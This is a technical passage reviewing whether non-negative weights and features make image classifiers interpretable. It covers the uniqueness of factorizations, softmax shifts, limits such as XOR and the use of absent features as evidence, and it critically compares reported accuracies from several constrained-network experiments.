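The matrix also has a trivial factorization, in which the components are its own three columns. The first component, (2, 1, 1, 0), makes up the first column by itself and has a coefficient of zero in the other two, so it has both a selective window and $r-1 = 2$ zeros. Yet this component is missing from the factorization above, which splits it into $a$ and $b$.

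One of Gillis and Rajkó's theorems rules out such splits, provided that the other components form a matrix of rank $r-1$ in the rows where the component is zero. The example has only one such row, whose other entries are 2 and 2, so the rank is 1. Adding a fifth row, (0, 1, 2), raises the rank to 2 and makes the first component unique.

Hu and colleagues state a full sufficient condition for uniqueness in their appendix, but they argue that their networks meet it because the weights are sparse, with only about 4% nonzero on ImageNet. This figure doesn't establish uniqueness, because the position of the zeros matters as well as their number.

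### Why one-hot labels favour class detectors

The condition on zeros also restricts what a unique feature can be. If every class occurs in the data, a one-hot label matrix with $C$ classes has rank $C$. A feature with zero weight for $C-1$ classes contributes to at most one class, so several classes can't share it as a part.

The same restriction follows from the labels alone, without any theorem about uniqueness. Suppose that $Y = WF$ holds exactly, with no negative numbers in $W$ or $F$. For a picture $i$ of class $y$ and any other class $c$,

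$$0 = Y_{ci} = \sum_k w_{ck} f_{ki}.$$

No term can be negative, so every term must be zero. If feature $k$ is active in this picture, its weight for every class other than $y$ is therefore zero. A feature that is active in some picture and has at least one positive weight is a class detector, meaning that it supports exactly one class and is zero in all pictures of other classes. If it were active in a picture of another class, the same argument would make its weight for $y$ zero too.

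For example, a mane feature can't support both zebras and horses, because it would give the horse a positive score in a picture of a zebra, where the label requires zero. In practice the fit is only approximate, so classes can share a feature, but this increases the error. If the feature adds 0.1 to a wrong class's score that would otherwise be zero, it adds 0.01 to the squared error for that picture.

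With as many features as classes, the exact factorization is unique, but each feature is only a rescaled copy of one class's labels and tells us nothing more. With more features than classes, the features might describe parts of a class, but the factorization is no longer unique. For example, if a bird class has two features, each with weight 1, their values only have to add up to 1 in each picture of that class. One feature could respond to birds facing left and the other to birds facing right, but an arbitrary split would work equally well.

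### What changes under softmax

A softmax classifier only has to score the correct class well above the others, not reproduce the label matrix, so classes can share features. For example, the weights for stripes and mane could be 1 and 1 for the zebra, 0 and 1.5 for the horse, and 1.5 and 0 for the tiger.

| Picture | Stripes, mane | Zebra score | Horse score | Tiger score | Probability of correct class |
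|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 10, 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 98.7% |
| Horse | 0, 10 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Tiger | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 99.3% |

Each feature supports two classes, and two features are enough for three classes. An exact factorization of the labels would need at least three features, one for each class.

The same freedom removes the guarantee of uniqueness. Suppose another network replaces the stripes feature $s$ with the mixture $s' = s + m$ and keeps the mane feature $m$. Substituting $s = s' - m$ into the tiger's score of $1.5s$ gives $1.5s' - 1.5m$, which has a negative weight. But softmax allows us to add $1.5m$ to all three scores:

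$$\text{zebra: } s' + 1.5m, \qquad \text{horse: } 3m, \qquad \text{tiger: } 1.5s'.$$

All features and weights are again non-negative, and every picture gets the same probabilities as before. This works for any softmax classifier that satisfies both constraints, provided its earlier layers are flexible enough to compute the mixture. Adding one non-negative feature to another never produces a negative value, and a shift can always make the weights non-negative. So the two constraints alone can't make a softmax classifier's features unique.

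Wang and colleagues apply ReLU to the features and class weights of a supervised classifier to "eliminate rotation symmetry", but the mixture above is not a rotation. In their contrastive setting, the same features appear on both sides of the inner product, so only rotations and reflections can leave the loss unchanged. A classifier's weights are separate from its features and can compensate for any invertible mixture of them. Wang and colleagues call the supervised version a preliminary study, and their uniqueness theorem doesn't cover it.

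Choosing between the equivalent solutions requires another criterion, and a penalty on size is one candidate. In the example, mixing raises the sum of the squared weights from 6.5 to 14.5 and also makes the features larger. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that a preference for small features can make them unique in a softmax classifier. In their model, each picture depends on several hidden variables that are never negative. Within a class, the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. The classes are equally frequent and have the same entropy, a measure of variability, and the network has exactly as many features as there are hidden variables.

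Under these assumptions, the cross-entropy loss alone determines the features only up to an invertible linear mixture. Zhou and Klindt then require non-negative features, hold their average variance within classes fixed, and choose the solution with the smallest mean squared feature values. Each feature then equals one hidden variable, apart from order and scale. Mixing independent variables adds no cross terms to the variance within a class, but it does add them to the squared class averages. These terms are positive when no values can be negative, so a mixture always has larger mean squared values than the unmixed features.

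This theorem assumes non-negative features but doesn't constrain the sign of the class weights. It also doesn't apply to a standard ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The differences between class scores depend on at most 999 independent directions in feature space. The features can vary along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 1,049, without changing any probability, so the loss doesn't determine the features along those directions.

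Zhou and Klindt tested the prediction on synthetic data by training the same networks with and without a final ReLU. All of them recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only networks that had the ReLU and were trained on data from the sparse non-negative model moved towards one variable per feature, and they did so slowly. When the hidden variables lay on a sphere, as in earlier theoretical work, the features stayed mixed even with the ReLU. Moderate departures from the other assumptions did little harm, but allowing negative hidden variables made the features align much less closely with individual variables.

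## Mathematical results on what the constraint prevents a network from expressing

A non-negativity constraint may rule out some classifiers altogether, depending on which layers it covers. If it covers only the last layer, the softmax shift can turn any ResNet classifier into a purely additive one with the same probabilities. But a network with a single output and no negative weights in any layer can't solve even some very simple tasks.

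### Non-negative weights in every layer

In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) investigated what inhibition adds to a network. The question came from neuroscience, as the nerve cells of some jellyfish only excite one another, while mammals also have inhibitory connections. They studied artificial networks with non-negative weights, biases of any value, and an activation function (the function a unit applies to its weighted sum, such as ReLU) that never decreases.

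Such a network preserves order. If every input value in $y$ is at least as high as in $x$, then every output for $y$ is at least as high as for $x$. In a single layer, the bias cancels and leaves

$$\Bigl(\sum_j w_{ij} y_j + b_i\Bigr) - \Bigl(\sum_j w_{ij} x_j + b_i\Bigr) = \sum_j w_{ij}(y_j - x_j) \ge 0.$$

The activation function keeps this order, and so does every further layer.

This rules out XOR ("exclusive or"), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Wang, Powell and colleagues illustrate it with a deer choosing leaves. The first input is 1 for a red leaf and 0 for a green one, and the second is 1 for a curved leaf and 0 for a straight one. Red straight leaves and green curved leaves are edible, and the other two kinds are toxic. Three of the four kinds are enough for the proof:

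| Leaf | Inputs | Correct output (1 = edible) |
|---|---|---|
| Green, straight | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Red, straight | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Red, curved | (1, 1) | 0 |

Each row raises one input and lowers none, so the network's output $F$ must satisfy $F(0,0) \le F(1,0) \le F(1,1)$. But the correct output falls in the last step. If $F(1,0)$ is above 0.5, then $F(1,1)$ is too, so the network is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of the two red leaves, however many layers and units it has. Networks without negative weights are therefore not universal approximators, unlike networks with signed weights, which with enough units can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded region.

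The same reasoning restricts the boundary between two classes. Suppose a network with two inputs assigns a point to a class when its output exceeds a threshold. If a point belongs to the class, so does every point above it and to its right. The boundary therefore can't slope upwards, because moving up or to the right from some points in the class would then lead out of it. The class can't be an enclosed region such as a disc, and it can't consist of separate pieces, because any two of its points connect through a point above and to the right of both.

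Wang, Powell and colleagues extend these results to convolutional networks, including those with max pooling and ResNet skip connections. In an image classifier without negative weights, brightening a pixel can never lower a class score, so an all-white image gets the highest possible score for every class.

ReLU makes the restriction tighter. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the inputs grow. Such a network cannot compute a score that rises as a patch brightens and then levels off, even though that score preserves order. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) concludes that networks without negative weights can need many more neurons than unconstrained networks to approximate order-preserving functions.

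Sartor and colleagues found two ways to recover all order-preserving functions. One alternates ReLU with its mirror image, $-\max(-x, 0)$, which is flat for positive inputs instead of negative ones. Three hidden layers are enough to fit any finite set of points from such a function this way. The other keeps ReLU but makes every weight zero or negative. Neither method lets a network represent XOR.

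### Comparing two class scores

The XOR proof concerns a single output, whereas an image classifier usually compares several scores. Giving the deer one score for "edible" and another for "toxic" solves the problem without any negative weights:

$$s_{\text{edible}} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_{\text{toxic}} = 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\, 0) + 0.5.$$

| Leaf | Inputs | Edible score | Toxic score |
|---|---|---|---|
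| Green, straight | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, straight | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Green, curved | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, curved | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |

Neither score falls, but the toxic score rises faster once both inputs are 1. Wang, Powell and colleagues write that their limits extend easily to more than two classes. This is true if each class has its own fixed threshold, but not if the network picks the class with the highest score.

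The leaf example is a case of a general result. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, show how to write any ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights. Their construction stores each signed number as a difference $a - b$. A positive weight acts on $a$ and $b$ separately, and a negative weight acts with its absolute value and swaps them. For the activation function, they use the identity

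$$\max(a - b,\, 0) = \max(a, b) - b,$$

so some units have to output the larger of two sums in place of a ReLU.

Each class score then has the form $s_c = g_c - h_c$, where neither $g_c$ nor $h_c$ involves a negative weight. Adding $\sum_j h_j$ to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and gives

$$s'_c = g_c + \sum_{j \ne c} h_j.$$

Evidence against the other classes is now added to the score of class $c$ instead of being subtracted from theirs. A wide enough classifier with no negative weights in any layer can therefore match the probabilities of any ReLU classifier, provided its units can take maxima.

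Zimmermann and Loho also trained such networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and report the median accuracy of ten runs. A fully connected network reached 98.30% with non-negative weights throughout and 98.39% without the constraint. A convolutional network reached 98.50% with the constraint and 99.19% without it. Allowing negative weights in the first layer alone raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 99.16%. These drops in accuracy are much smaller than the XOR proof might suggest, but MNIST is too easy for us to infer much from them about photographs.

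### Negative weights in the earlier layers

Designers of interpretable classifiers usually require non-negative weights only in the last layer and leave the signs of earlier weights free. A class score can't fall when a penultimate feature rises, but it can fall when a pixel gets brighter. This lets a single score represent XOR. With the features $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$ and a weight of 1 for each, the score is 1 when exactly one of the two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The subtraction happens one layer earlier, so the last layer needs no negative weights.

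Some depth is necessary, however. An, Boussaid and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights*, prove that a score is convex in the input if a single ReLU layer with free signs feeds non-negative output weights. Such a score can't pick out a middle value. If $x$ is 0 for a black wing, 1 for a grey one and 2 for a white one, a convex score that is low for black and white must be low for grey too. A second ReLU layer solves this:

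$$\text{grey} = \max\bigl(1 - \max(x - 1,\, 0) - \max(1 - x,\, 0),\; 0\bigr),$$

which is 1 for the grey wing and 0 for the others.

An and colleagues prove that a network can separate any finite classes that don't overlap if its first hidden layer has weights of either sign, its second has weights of zero or less, and its output weights all share one sign. They make the output weights non-positive, but swapping the roles of a class and the other classes in their proof gives the non-negative version. Each class score is then positive for pictures in the class and negative for all others, so the result doesn't depend on softmax. A ResNet-50 has 49 layers with weights of either sign before its last layer, far more than the theorem needs.

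The features in this proof are class detectors rather than parts shared between classes. The construction divides each class into clusters and gives every cluster a feature that is zero for all pictures outside the class. The theorem guarantees that a constrained last layer can classify correctly, but its proof relies on the kind of features that explain least.

### Features that signal an absence

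Free signs in the earlier layers also allow negative evidence to return. Suppose that an earlier layer measures stripes with a number $d$ between 0 and 1. The next layer can compute $1 - d$, which is high when there are no stripes. If this feature has a weight of 2 for the horse, it contributes

$$2(1 - d) = 2 - 2d,$$

exactly as a bias of 2 and a weight of −2 on stripes would. The horse score is purely additive, yet stripes still lower it.

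Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, use evidence of this kind openly. They point out that researchers mean two things by negative reasoning. In ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, the presence of a pattern can lower a class score through a negative weight. In their own classifier, Classification-by-Components (CBC), the absence of a pattern can support a class. If $d_k$ is the probability that pattern $k$ is in the picture, the score is

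$$p_c = \sum_k \bigl[ u_{ck} d_k + v_{ck}(1 - d_k) \bigr] = \sum_k (u_{ck} - v_{ck}) d_k + \sum_k v_{ck}.$$

The weights $u_{ck}$ for presence and $v_{ck}$ for absence are non-negative and sum to 1 for each class. The second form is an ordinary last layer with a bias, and its weight for a pattern is negative whenever $v_{ck} > u_{ck}$.

In one CBC example, the lack of a cardinal's broad beak supports classifying a bird as a vermilion flycatcher. In another, the lack of water in the background supports "cardinal", because the training pictures rarely show cardinals near the coast. CBC labels these contributions as evidence from absence, but a standard network with a constrained last layer doesn't. Someone who inspects a "no stripes" feature in such a network may find that the pictures activating it most show horses, cars and clouds, and could easily dismiss it as a meaningless mixture or name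 it after something else the pictures happen to share.

Zimmermann and Loho demonstrated the effect on MNIST. They computed each class score as the difference between two networks whose weights were non-negative after the first layer. The first network received the picture, and the second received it with black and white reversed. The first network's gradients followed the strokes in the picture. For a picture of a 3, the second network's gradients for the classes 6, 8 and 9 clustered in the gaps between the arches, where strokes were missing.

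### When a constraint on the last layer restricts the classifier

The limitation is clearest with a single sigmoid output, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which turns one score $s$ into a probability. Medical classifiers often use one for each finding because a patient can have several. If the weights and features are non-negative, only the bias can lower the class's score. With a bias of −3, every picture gets a probability of at least 4.7%. A zebra detector with the features "stripes" and "orange fur" would give a tiger at least as high a score as a zebra with equally strong stripes. A second output for "not a zebra" could use orange fur as positive evidence, but with only one output, an earlier layer has to compute something like "stripes without orange fur".

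A ReLU before the last layer can also discard information from signed features. If a vision transformer has a feature with the value 2 for orange birds, 0 for grey ones and −2 for blue ones, the ReLU turns these values into 2, 0 and 0, and the feature no longer distinguishes grey birds from blue ones. Splitting each feature in two, as described earlier, avoids the loss but doubles the width. At the original width, a network trained with the ReLU could learn to add 2 first, giving 4, 2 and 0. However, zero would then mean "blue" instead of "no colour", and the feature would be active for grey birds even though they are neither orange nor blue.

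A limit on the number of features per class can also make the constraint restrictive. Take a zebra with stripes and a mane, a horse with only a mane and a tiger with only stripes. If weights can be negative, one nonzero weight per class is more than enough:

| Picture | Zebra score: 0.5 | Horse score: 1 − stripes | Tiger score: 1 − mane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
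| Tiger | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a zebra has a mane and stripes, a tiger has only stripes, and a horse has only a mane. A non-negative layer cannot separate the three with one nonzero weight per class. The zebra and tiger pictures differ only in the mane, so adding a mane must raise the zebra score by more than the tiger score. The zebra's weight for the mane must therefore exceed the tiger's, which is at least zero. By the same comparison with the horse, the zebra also needs a positive weight for stripes. In general, a class needs a positive weight for a feature if some rival differs from it only by lacking that feature. If each class is limited to five features and six rivals each lack a different one, no choice of non-negative weights and biases separates the class from all six.

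### Nested classes

Some classes have all the features of another class, as a zebra has all the features of a horse. Saralajew and colleagues use such classes to argue for negative reasoning, in which the absence of a feature can count as evidence for a class. In their thought experiment, class A has all of class B's features plus one more, and every feature counts equally. If B has $N$ features, it loses $1/N$ of its evidence when one is missing, whereas A loses only $1/(N+1)$. If the absence of the extra feature counts as evidence for B, both classes have $N + 1$ pieces of evidence.

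The problem is most obvious when the weights are binary (0 or 1). Suppose A has features 1, 2 and 3, B has only 1 and 2, and each feature has the value 1 when present.

| Last layer | Picture of A: score for A, B | Picture of B: score for A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Weight of −1 on feature 3 for B | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Absence of feature 3 counts 1 for B | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Real-valued weights: A (1, 1, 2), B (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 4, 3 | 2, 3 |
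| Binary weights with biases of −1.5 for A and −1 for B | 1.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

With binary weights, a typical picture of B produces a tie. A negative weight on feature 3 doesn't break the tie, because the feature is zero in that picture and its weight has no effect. Treating the feature's absence as evidence does break the tie, so the two meanings of negative reasoning are not interchangeable in a layer without biases.

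Real-valued weights solve the problem without any negative evidence, but they make the explanation harder to follow. Features 1 and 2 now count for more in B than in A, even though both classes have them. Saralajew and colleagues criticise PIP-Net, whose class weights are non-negative but otherwise unrestricted, for a similar imbalance. On the CUB bird pictures, its average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. It also misclassified a fish crow as a common raven because a hooked-beak pattern had a larger weight than the best match, a feather pattern that correctly indicated a crow.

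The biases in the last row follow a general rule. Let $a_{ck}$ be 1 if class $c$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $n_c$ be the number of features that the class has. The number of mismatches between a picture and the class is

$$\sum_k (f_k - a_{ck})^2 = \sum_k f_k - 2\sum_k a_{ck} f_k + n_c.$$

The first sum is the same for every class, so the class with the fewest mismatches has the highest $\sum_k a_{ck} f_k - n_c/2$. Binary weights and a bias of $-n_c/2$ therefore correctly classify every picture whose features exactly match those of its class, as long as no two classes have the same features.

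If every class has the same number of features, as in QPM (a classifier with binary weights), this bias is the same for all classes, so the layer doesn't need it. If two different sets are the same size, neither can contain the other. But the pictures still have to match the sets, so B needs a third feature that is present in its pictures and missing from A's. If the birds have no such feature, the network would have to learn one that signals the absence of feature 3.

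Requiring the weights of each class to add up to 1 makes nested classes harder to separate. If no feature exceeds 1, no score can exceed 1. A picture of A contains every feature that B gives weight to, so B gets the maximum score and A can at best tie. Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of CBC with this rule and without negative reasoning, which is the use of a feature's absence as evidence. It classified only 28.6% of the CUB test pictures correctly, compared with 87.8% for the full CBC. They attribute the difference to negative reasoning, but they also list PIP-Net at 84.3%, and its last layer uses no negative reasoning either. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from combining positive-only evidence with weights that must add up to 1, not from the sign constraint alone. The remaining 3.5 points between PIP-Net and CBC may partly reflect negative reasoning, but the two classifiers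 also differ in their training loss and in how they scale the weights.

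## Training experiments that compare networks with and without the constraint

In theory, requiring non-negative class weights doesn't limit a softmax classifier that uses a ResNet's non-negative features, and it doesn't make those features unique. But the constraint may still affect which classifier the network reaches, because training follows gradients from a random starting point. To test this, researchers have trained networks in pairs, one with the constraint and one without it.

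### Early experiments on whole networks

Jacek Zurada and his co-authors ran several early comparisons. In *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, Zurada (2014) wrote that neural networks are hard to understand partly because of "cancellations of terms". In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) therefore constrained a network's weights to be non-negative. They trained networks on the MNIST digits and on Reuters news articles sorted by topic, and compared the learned patterns with those of ordinary networks, PCA and NMF. They concluded that the constraint makes it easier to interpret how a network operates.

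Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, used a penalty instead of a strict requirement. Each weight $w$ adds to the loss

$$\alpha_1 |w| + \frac{\alpha_2}{2} w^2 \;\text{ if } w < 0, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

An earlier version had only the squared term, which is weak for small numbers, so many weights stayed slightly negative. With both terms, most weights became non-negative, though not all.

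Their networks began as autoencoders, which learn to rebuild their input from a smaller set of hidden values. Ayinde and Zurada trained two autoencoders in turn, stacked their encoding layers, added a softmax layer and then fine-tuned the whole stack on labels. They repeated this ten times on MNIST and on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. These are the average accuracies before and after the fine-tuning:

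| Autoencoder | MNIST before | MNIST after | NORB before | NORB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 73.5% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.4% |
| With the penalty on negative weights | 84.7% | 97.4% | 69.5% | 81.2% |

The penalty improved accuracy considerably when the hidden layers had been trained only on unlabelled images. After fine-tuning, the penalised networks were 0.2 to 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. On NORB, the ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point across the ten runs, so a gap of 0.2 points means little.

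Ayinde and Zurada judged readability by looking at the weights. On MNIST, the first-layer weights in the ordinary autoencoder resembled blurred digits, while those in the penalised autoencoder resembled short strokes and dots. They also trained a small network on the Reuters articles and traced its topics to lists of words. The topics "earn" (company earnings) and "acq" (acquisitions) both depended mainly on the same two hidden units and differed only in a weaker third one. A person can trace each topic to its words, but needs the exact weights to see why an article is assigned to one topic rather than the other.

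Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, tested the constraint using a tool called OpenBox. A ReLU network acts as a linear classifier as long as the same units stay active. OpenBox computes this classifier exactly, which gives one weight per pixel for each class. They trained networks with only ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags, and coats from pullovers, in small greyscale images. The constrained networks' weights had to be both non-negative and sparse, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two constraints.

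| Model | Boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Constrained network | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Constrained logistic regression | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Constrained logistic regression, labels swapped | 98.9% | 79.1% |

The constraint barely reduced the networks' accuracy, but it reduced that of logistic regression by up to 22 percentage points. Logistic regression has a single score, and with non-negative weights a brighter pixel can only raise it. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which class the score represents, and swapping the labels raised accuracy from 77.6% to 98.9%. The networks had two scores to compare, as well as hidden layers.

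The constraints also made the network simpler on boots and bags, where the training pictures fell into three linear regions instead of 78. On coats and pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18. Chu and colleagues plotted the pixel weights for the region with the most pictures and found the constrained network's weights much easier to understand. Those weights highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover, while the unconstrained network's weights looked cluttered. However, each plot covers only one class, and a pixel that stands out for coats may count even more towards pullovers.

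### Accuracy with a constrained last layer

Wang and colleagues constrained only the end of the network. Their non-negative cross-entropy loss applies ReLU to the features and the class weights, and is otherwise the same as standard cross-entropy. They compared it with standard cross-entropy on ImageNet-100, using a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. In half of the comparisons, they added a projector, a two-layer network with 2,048 outputs that transforms the features before the last layer.

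| Training | Ordinary loss | Non-negative loss |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| From scratch, with projector | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuned after training without labels | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with projector | 81.1% | 82.0% |

The non-negative loss did better in every comparison. Without a projector, the ReLU on the features has no effect, because a ResNet's penultimate features are already non-negative. The gain of 2.5 points in the first row must therefore come from the constraint on the class weights. The constraint must have helped by changing the course of training, since it adds no expressive power and an unconstrained last layer could have learned the same non-negative weights.

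One possible reason is speed, since Wang and colleagues found that networks trained about twice as fast with the non-negative loss before the 40th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). The runs from scratch lasted 100 epochs, so a longer schedule might narrow the gap.

Another possibility is that ReLU removed many connections, since about half of the weights may have started at zero with no gradient to make them positive. Weight decay can't make them positive either, because it only shrinks the negative parameter behind each of these weights towards zero. The constrained network's last layer would then have been missing a random half of its connections, which may itself have reduced overfitting. Wang and colleagues don't report the class weights of these networks. A fair control would be a signed last layer with a random half of its weights fixed at zero.

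The projector rows also suggest that the benefit isn't specific to non-negativity. Adding a projector to the ordinary loss gave 78.4% accuracy, almost as much as the non-negative loss gave without one. The two improvements overlapped, since non-negativity added only 0.8 points with the projector in place when training from scratch. The comparison doesn't include a measure of spread for any figure. In the paper's other experiments on ImageNet-100, accuracy typically varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points between runs, so a difference of 2.5 points is probably more than chance, but 0.8 is less certain.

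Hu and colleagues, a separate team, applied the same two constraints to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 74.62% to 76.73%. This gain of 2.1 points comes close to replicating the main result, a gain of 2.5 points on ImageNet-100. Both teams found that a constrained last layer can be trained without losing accuracy, at least with a ResNet-18 and 100 classes.

### Features learned without labels

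Wang and colleagues' evidence on interpretability comes from contrastive learning; they didn't measure how interpretable their supervised networks were. They applied ReLU to the projector's outputs in SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that trains a ResNet followed by a projector.

The constraint made the features much sparser. On CIFAR-10, about 90% of the constrained network's features were zero for any given picture, whereas the ordinary network had almost no zeros. The pictures that activated a feature most also looked more alike. Most features of the constrained network favoured one class, while a single feature in the ordinary network might respond most strongly to both deer and aeroplanes.

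Wang and colleagues quantified this with a class consistency rate, the share of a feature's activating pictures that belong to the most common class among them. The constrained network scored much higher, but the comparison may be unfair. In the ordinary network, nearly every picture gives every feature a nonzero value. If any nonzero value counts as activation, every feature in that network would score about 10%, whatever it responds to, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes. The measure also favors features that detect a single class. A stripes feature that zebras and tigers activate equally often could score at most 50%, even though it would explain more than a feature for zebras alone.

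A further experiment suggests that the constraint produces class detectors when labels are available. Wang and colleagues trained a contrastive network on CIFAR-10, counting any two pictures of the same class as a match. Most of the activity then fell on ten features, the same as the number of classes. They present this as a success because their uniqueness theorem predicts one feature per hidden class. But a feature that means "deer" does little to explain why the network classifies a picture as a deer.

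ReLU left some features permanently inactive, which wasted part of the network's capacity. Wang and colleagues excluded these features from their visualisations and consistency measurements, so the results describe only the features that remained active after training.

Accuracy rose slightly. The usual test, called linear probing, freezes the network and trains a new last layer on its features.

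| Dataset | Linear probing: ordinary | Linear probing: non-negative | Fine-tuning: ordinary | Fine-tuning: non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6% | 59.7% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 68.7% | 69.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% |

On altered versions of ImageNet-100, such as sketches and painting-style pictures, the average accuracy gain was 1.4 points. However, these accuracies come from the ResNet's own output, as is customary, while the sparsity and consistency results come from the projector's output. A network that classified with the interpretable features would need the projector.

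Wang and colleagues tested the projector's 2,048 features separately, and there too the constrained version did better, with 68.9% on ImageNet-100 against 66.8%. They then kept only a quarter of the features:

| Features kept | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5% | 68.9% |

In the ordinary network, it hardly mattered which quarter of the features was kept, because any quarter contained most of the information. In the constrained network, keeping a random quarter lost 4.6 points, but keeping the most active quarter lost nothing. The constraint had concentrated the useful information in a smaller group of features and made that group easy to find, so someone inspecting features one by one can ignore the other three quarters.

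### Non-negativity or ReLU?

Softplus or a sigmoid would satisfy the same constraint without producing ReLU's exact zeros, so some of the benefits may come from ReLU rather than from non-negativity.

Wang and colleagues compared the constraint with another way of encouraging sparsity, an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the features to the loss. On CIFAR-10, linear probing accuracy was 88.0% for an ordinary contrastive network, 87.2% with the penalty and 88.6% with ReLU. Only 0.03% of the penalised features were zero, compared with 69.65% under ReLU. But counting zeros is unfair to the penalty, because an L1 penalty trained by gradient descent makes values small but seldom exactly zero, and Wang and colleagues counted a feature as zero only if it was below 0.00001. It would be fairer to set the penalised network's small values to zero and then measure how much accuracy it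 lost.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) test the constraint more directly in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on a list of named concepts, such as "spotted fur", and classifies it using only those scores. Their version builds on CLIP, which represents pictures and texts in the same space. It also scores each class name on the same concepts and uses these text scores in place of class weights. The model applies ReLU to both sets of scores, multiplies them concept by concept and adds up the largest products, so concepts can only add to a class score.

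One experiment replaced ReLU with other functions and measured how concentrated the concept scores were. The measure was the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of each list of scores, after scaling the list to Euclidean length 1. A scaled list with $m$ equal nonzero scores and zeros elsewhere has an L1 norm of $\sqrt{m}$, so squaring the norm gives a rough count of the active concepts.

| Function | Picture: L1 norm | Picture: rough count | Class name: L1 norm | Class name: rough count |
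|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (signed scores) | 63.0 | 3,970 | 60.7 | 3,680 |
| Squaring | 58.8 | 3,460 | 23.5 | 550 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7 | 137 | 11.7 | 137 |
| ReLU | 2.7 | 7 | 5.7 | 32 |

Squaring, sigmoid and ReLU all keep the scores non-negative, but the rough count for a picture's explanation ranges from 7 to 3,460 depending on the function. Non-negativity alone therefore doesn't make an explanation short, and the choice of function matters far more.

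Shi and colleagues report that ReLU raised the average match between a picture and its predicted class from 0.002 to 0.271, which they take as a sign of greater confidence. But the match adds up only the largest products of two scaled lists, so it rises almost automatically when the lists are concentrated in a few entries. They also write that the added sparsity did not reduce accuracy, but their comparison lists no accuracies for the four versions. The concepts in this model get their meaning from labels, because an object detector marks which ones appear in each training picture. So the experiment can show that ReLU makes explanations shorter, but not that it makes unlabelled features meaningful.

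### Measuring what each feature adds

Sparsity is easy to count, but disentanglement, the degree to which each feature carries information that the others do not, is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues use a score called SEPIN@k. For each feature $f_i$, it takes the conditional mutual information $I(x; f_i \mid f_{\neq i})$, which is how much the feature tells us about the picture $x$ that all the other features together do not. It then averages the $k$ highest values:

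$$\text{SEPIN@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I\bigl(x;\, f_{r_i} \mid f_{\neq r_i}\bigr),$$

where $r_1$ is the feature with the highest value, $r_2$ the next, and so on. If two features are copies of each other, both get zero, because neither adds anything to the other.

Nobody can compute this information exactly for photographs. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the contrastive loss, by checking how much harder it becomes to match two copies of a picture when one feature is missing. These are their results on ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100:

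| Network | Top feature | Top 10 | Top 100 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 7.43 | 5.93 | 3.87 | 0.48 |

The top feature scores about eight times as high with the constraint, but the average over all features is nearly the same. Of the 2,048 features, the best 100 account for about 39% of the total score in the constrained network and 7% in the ordinary one. The constraint redistributed the separate information without increasing it, which agrees with the experiment that kept only a quarter of the features. Features that never activate also lower the overall average, since removing them changes nothing.

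A feature can have a high SEPIN score even if a person can't name it. For example, a feature that responds to both lipstick and boars scores well if no other feature responds to either. The estimate also depends on how large the feature is relative to the rest of the feature vector. Deleting one of the few large entries in a sparse vector changes the similarity between two pictures more than deleting one of 2,048 modest entries, so ReLU may raise the top scores partly for this reason.

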